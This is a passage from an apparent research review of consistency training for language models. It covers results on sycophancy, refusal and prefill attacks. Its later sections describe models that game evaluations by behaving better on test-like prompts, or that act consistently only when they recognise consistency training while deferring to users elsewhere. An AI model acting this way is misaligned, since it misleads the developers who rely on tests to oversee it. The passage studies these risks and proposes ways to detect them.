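BCT on disguised harmful requests cut the sycophancy ratio to 0.42, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. BCT on sycophancy data was less effective, leaving the same model at about 0.66. Gautam and colleagues suggest that training on harmful requests taught a more stable refusal that carried over to other kinds of pressure. This explanation is hard to accept because the attack success rate on harmful requests, which the training was meant to reduce, did not improve.

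The 0.87 in the last row probably has the wrong label. In the main text, Gautam and colleagues report it as the attack success rate, up from 0.49, and explain that a model trained to stay calm and keep helping will also help with dangerous requests. But their appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Shah, who did the experiment, also reports them as refusals in a LessWrong post. If they are refusals, the training made the model considerably safer on this test. Ordinary instruction tuning raised refusals to 0.65, so about two fifths of the gain would come from fine-tuning in general.

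The calm training had other harmful side effects. Arguments for a wrong answer swayed the model 14 points more than before, which Shah attributes to its learning to engage with other views instead of pushing back. The training's effect on resistance to harmful personas depended on where the biographical facts appeared. The average safety score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after it. Shah's post, however, reports no significant change in the second case.

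These results show that transfer happens, but not how often. In a later post, Gautam, Shah and colleagues write that they "cherry-picked" the strongest methods for the comparison. The comparison covers a single model, and its table has no ordinary fine-tuning run as a baseline. All three kinds of training lowered the prefill attack rate, so any fine-tuning might have done the same.

### Consistent only in tests

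Most tests of generalisation use new questions or cues but keep the same kind of task. For instance, OPCT and RMCT both reduced sycophancy on held-out multiple-choice questions with added text, but the training data had the same form. The internal methods that Gautam and colleagues tested did much worse on a broader test of sycophancy than on such questions.

Imran and colleagues, who developed RMCT, worry that a model could be consistent on the prompts used for training and testing but not in real use. They would like to use consistency training against evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test. They would train the model to behave on test-like prompts as it does on realistic ones, even if that means misbehaving more in tests. Developers could then see the problem and correct it with other training. But if the consistency held only for the realistic-looking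 prompts the developers had written, they would wrongly conclude that their tests reflected real use.

A capable model might also recognise when it is being trained or tested for consistency, and behave consistently only then. Imran and colleagues call this consistency training gaming, and expect the risk to be greatest when another part of training still rewards the original fault. Suppose human raters prefer answers that agree with them, while a consistency objective penalises agreement on paired prompts. A model could do well on both by ignoring the user's opinion when a prompt resembles the paired data and deferring to it otherwise.

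They don't report a case of this happening, but they consider the risk serious enough to advise against making consistency training a standard part of safety training until researchers understand it better. For now, they suggest keeping a consistency-trained copy alongside the main model. If the two behave very differently in a safety test, the main model may be responding to signs that it is being tested. The difference could also come from an unrelated change caused by the training, so developers would have to investigate before drawing a conclusion.
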